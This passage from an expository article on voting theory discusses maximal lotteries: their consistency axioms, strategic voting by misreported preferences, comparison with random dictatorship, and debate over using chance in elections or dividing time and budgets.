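Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency but not reinforcement. The cycle abc, bca, cab and the opposite cycle acb, cba, bac have the same unique maximal lottery, which gives each alternative one third. When the two groups merge, every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal. Under reinforcement, only the lottery the two groups share could be chosen. This failure can occur only when the merged electorate has more than one maximal lottery, because any lottery that is maximal for both groups is also maximal for the merged electorate.

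The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of possible alternatives. The proof turns unequal probabilities into equal ones by adding clones, and finely divided probabilities can require many clones. Brandl and Brandt showed that, in their framework, no fixed finite number of alternatives is enough. With five or more possible alternatives, another rule satisfies both axioms but sometimes returns additional lotteries with irrational probabilities. With four or more, another rule satisfies them but leaves out some of the maximal lotteries. Neither construction works in the original 2016 framework, which allows only rational probabilities and assumes a stronger form of continuity, so whether a finite number is enough there remains open. This matters little in practice, because even with a finite supply, a rule that satisfies both axioms can return only lotteries that are approximately maximal.

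The 2026 paper shows that a rule returning only the maximal lotteries with rational probabilities satisfies every assumption except the requirement to include all mixtures. That requirement is therefore necessary in the finite-electorate framework. It is still unknown whether it is necessary in the original framework, and whether the theorem needs homogeneity, the condition that copying the electorate does not change the result.

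One shortcoming of the rule itself is that adding an alternative that is not a clone can help an existing one. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), two of three voters prefer a₁ to a₂, so a₂ has no chance. Adding a third alternative that beats a₁ but loses to a₂ creates a cycle, and each of the three then has probability one third. However, a maximal lottery remains maximal when an alternative that has no chance under it is removed. Schulze's rule lacks this stability, as the withdrawal of d in the 15-voter election showed.

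Voters can also gain by misstating their preferences. The 60-voter election from the first section has a cycle in which a beats b by 6, b beats c by 24, and c beats a by 10. The maximal lottery assigns 60% to a, 25% to b and 15% to c. If one of the 23 abc voters submits bac instead, the margin of a over b falls to 4, and the probabilities become 63% for a, 26% for b and 11% for c. By ranking a lower, this voter raises the probability of a, their favorite, and reduces that of c, their least preferred alternative.

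Random dictatorship never rewards a voter for lying, because a ballot matters only when its owner is drawn. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that it is the only anonymous rule with this property that never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative. An anonymous, efficient rule that satisfies composition consistency must therefore allow some manipulation. Maximal lotteries allow it only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker proved that when there is one, no voter can lie to obtain a lottery that is more likely to give them a better result than a worse one.

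### Should chance decide an election?

Brandl and colleagues concede that using a lottery in a high-stakes election, such as one for president, would be highly controversial, but they note that the Athenians selected officials by lot and regarded this as a principal characteristic of democracy. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who studied a close variant of maximal lotteries in 1992, saw nothing unfair in the method but doubted whether every society would accept so much reliance on chance.

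The strongest reply is that maximal lotteries use chance only if every alternative loses to another or there is an exact tie. Almost all the political elections that Todd and Volić examined had a Condorcet winner, whom a maximal lottery elects with certainty. Random dictatorship, by contrast, uses chance unless every voter has the same favourite. If 90% of voters rank the same candidate first, it still elects someone else one time in ten.

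This reply is less convincing when a cycle occurs. In the twelve-voter election, Ranked Pairs, Schulze's rule and Kemeny's rule all elect a version of a without any draw. A maximal lottery has an even chance of electing b or c instead. Its supporters can answer that electing a with certainty is also objectionable, because a majority of seven to five prefers c to a. But the same kind of objection remains after a draw, because a majority will prefer another alternative to whichever one is selected. The lottery guarantees that no other lottery would have beaten it on average before the draw.

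A second reply is that maximal lotteries usually give a chance to only a few alternatives. Brandt, in *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, reports simulations that counted how many alternatives had a positive probability. With 501 voters the results were as follows:

| Number of alternatives | One has all the probability | Three share it | Five share it | Seven or more share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
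| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | – | – |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.5% | – |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |

The figures, which leave out very small shares, show that a long list does not turn the election into a draw among everyone on it, but that some randomness is common. Even with few possible winners, this randomness matters if voters care greatly about which of them is elected. With the 60 voters, for instance, the lottery involves only three alternatives, but their chances are 60%, 25% and 15%.

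How much the randomness matters depends on the stakes and on how often people vote. Risk-averse voters may reject a lottery in a single important election even if they like its average result. In repeated decisions, luck evens out. Brandl and colleagues suggest using maximal lotteries to choose where coworkers have lunch each day, or the next song on an internet radio station. The organisers could store everyone's rankings and draw again each time. They would not need to record earlier results to keep the process fair.

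A group can also treat the probabilities as shares of time or money instead of drawing a winner, and both axioms remain meaningful. If the twelve voters are choosing among programmes for a shared hall, the lottery becomes a timetable that gives a₂ six months of the year, c four and b two. If two departments would each divide a budget in the same way, population consistency requires that they can keep this division after they merge. Composition consistency ensures that submitting a second version of a project does not increase its total funding.

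This division may be unfair, because a maximal lottery gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner, however narrow the majority. If 51 members want a hall for concerts and 49 want it for sport, the hall would never be used for sport, whereas random dictatorship would give sport 49% of the time. Brandt compares the two approaches with three voters, two of whom prefer a to b. Electing a satisfies two thirds of the voters, while dividing the probability in proportion to support satisfies five ninths on average. But the proportional division gives the minority something, which can matter more than the average when the same people share a hall for years.
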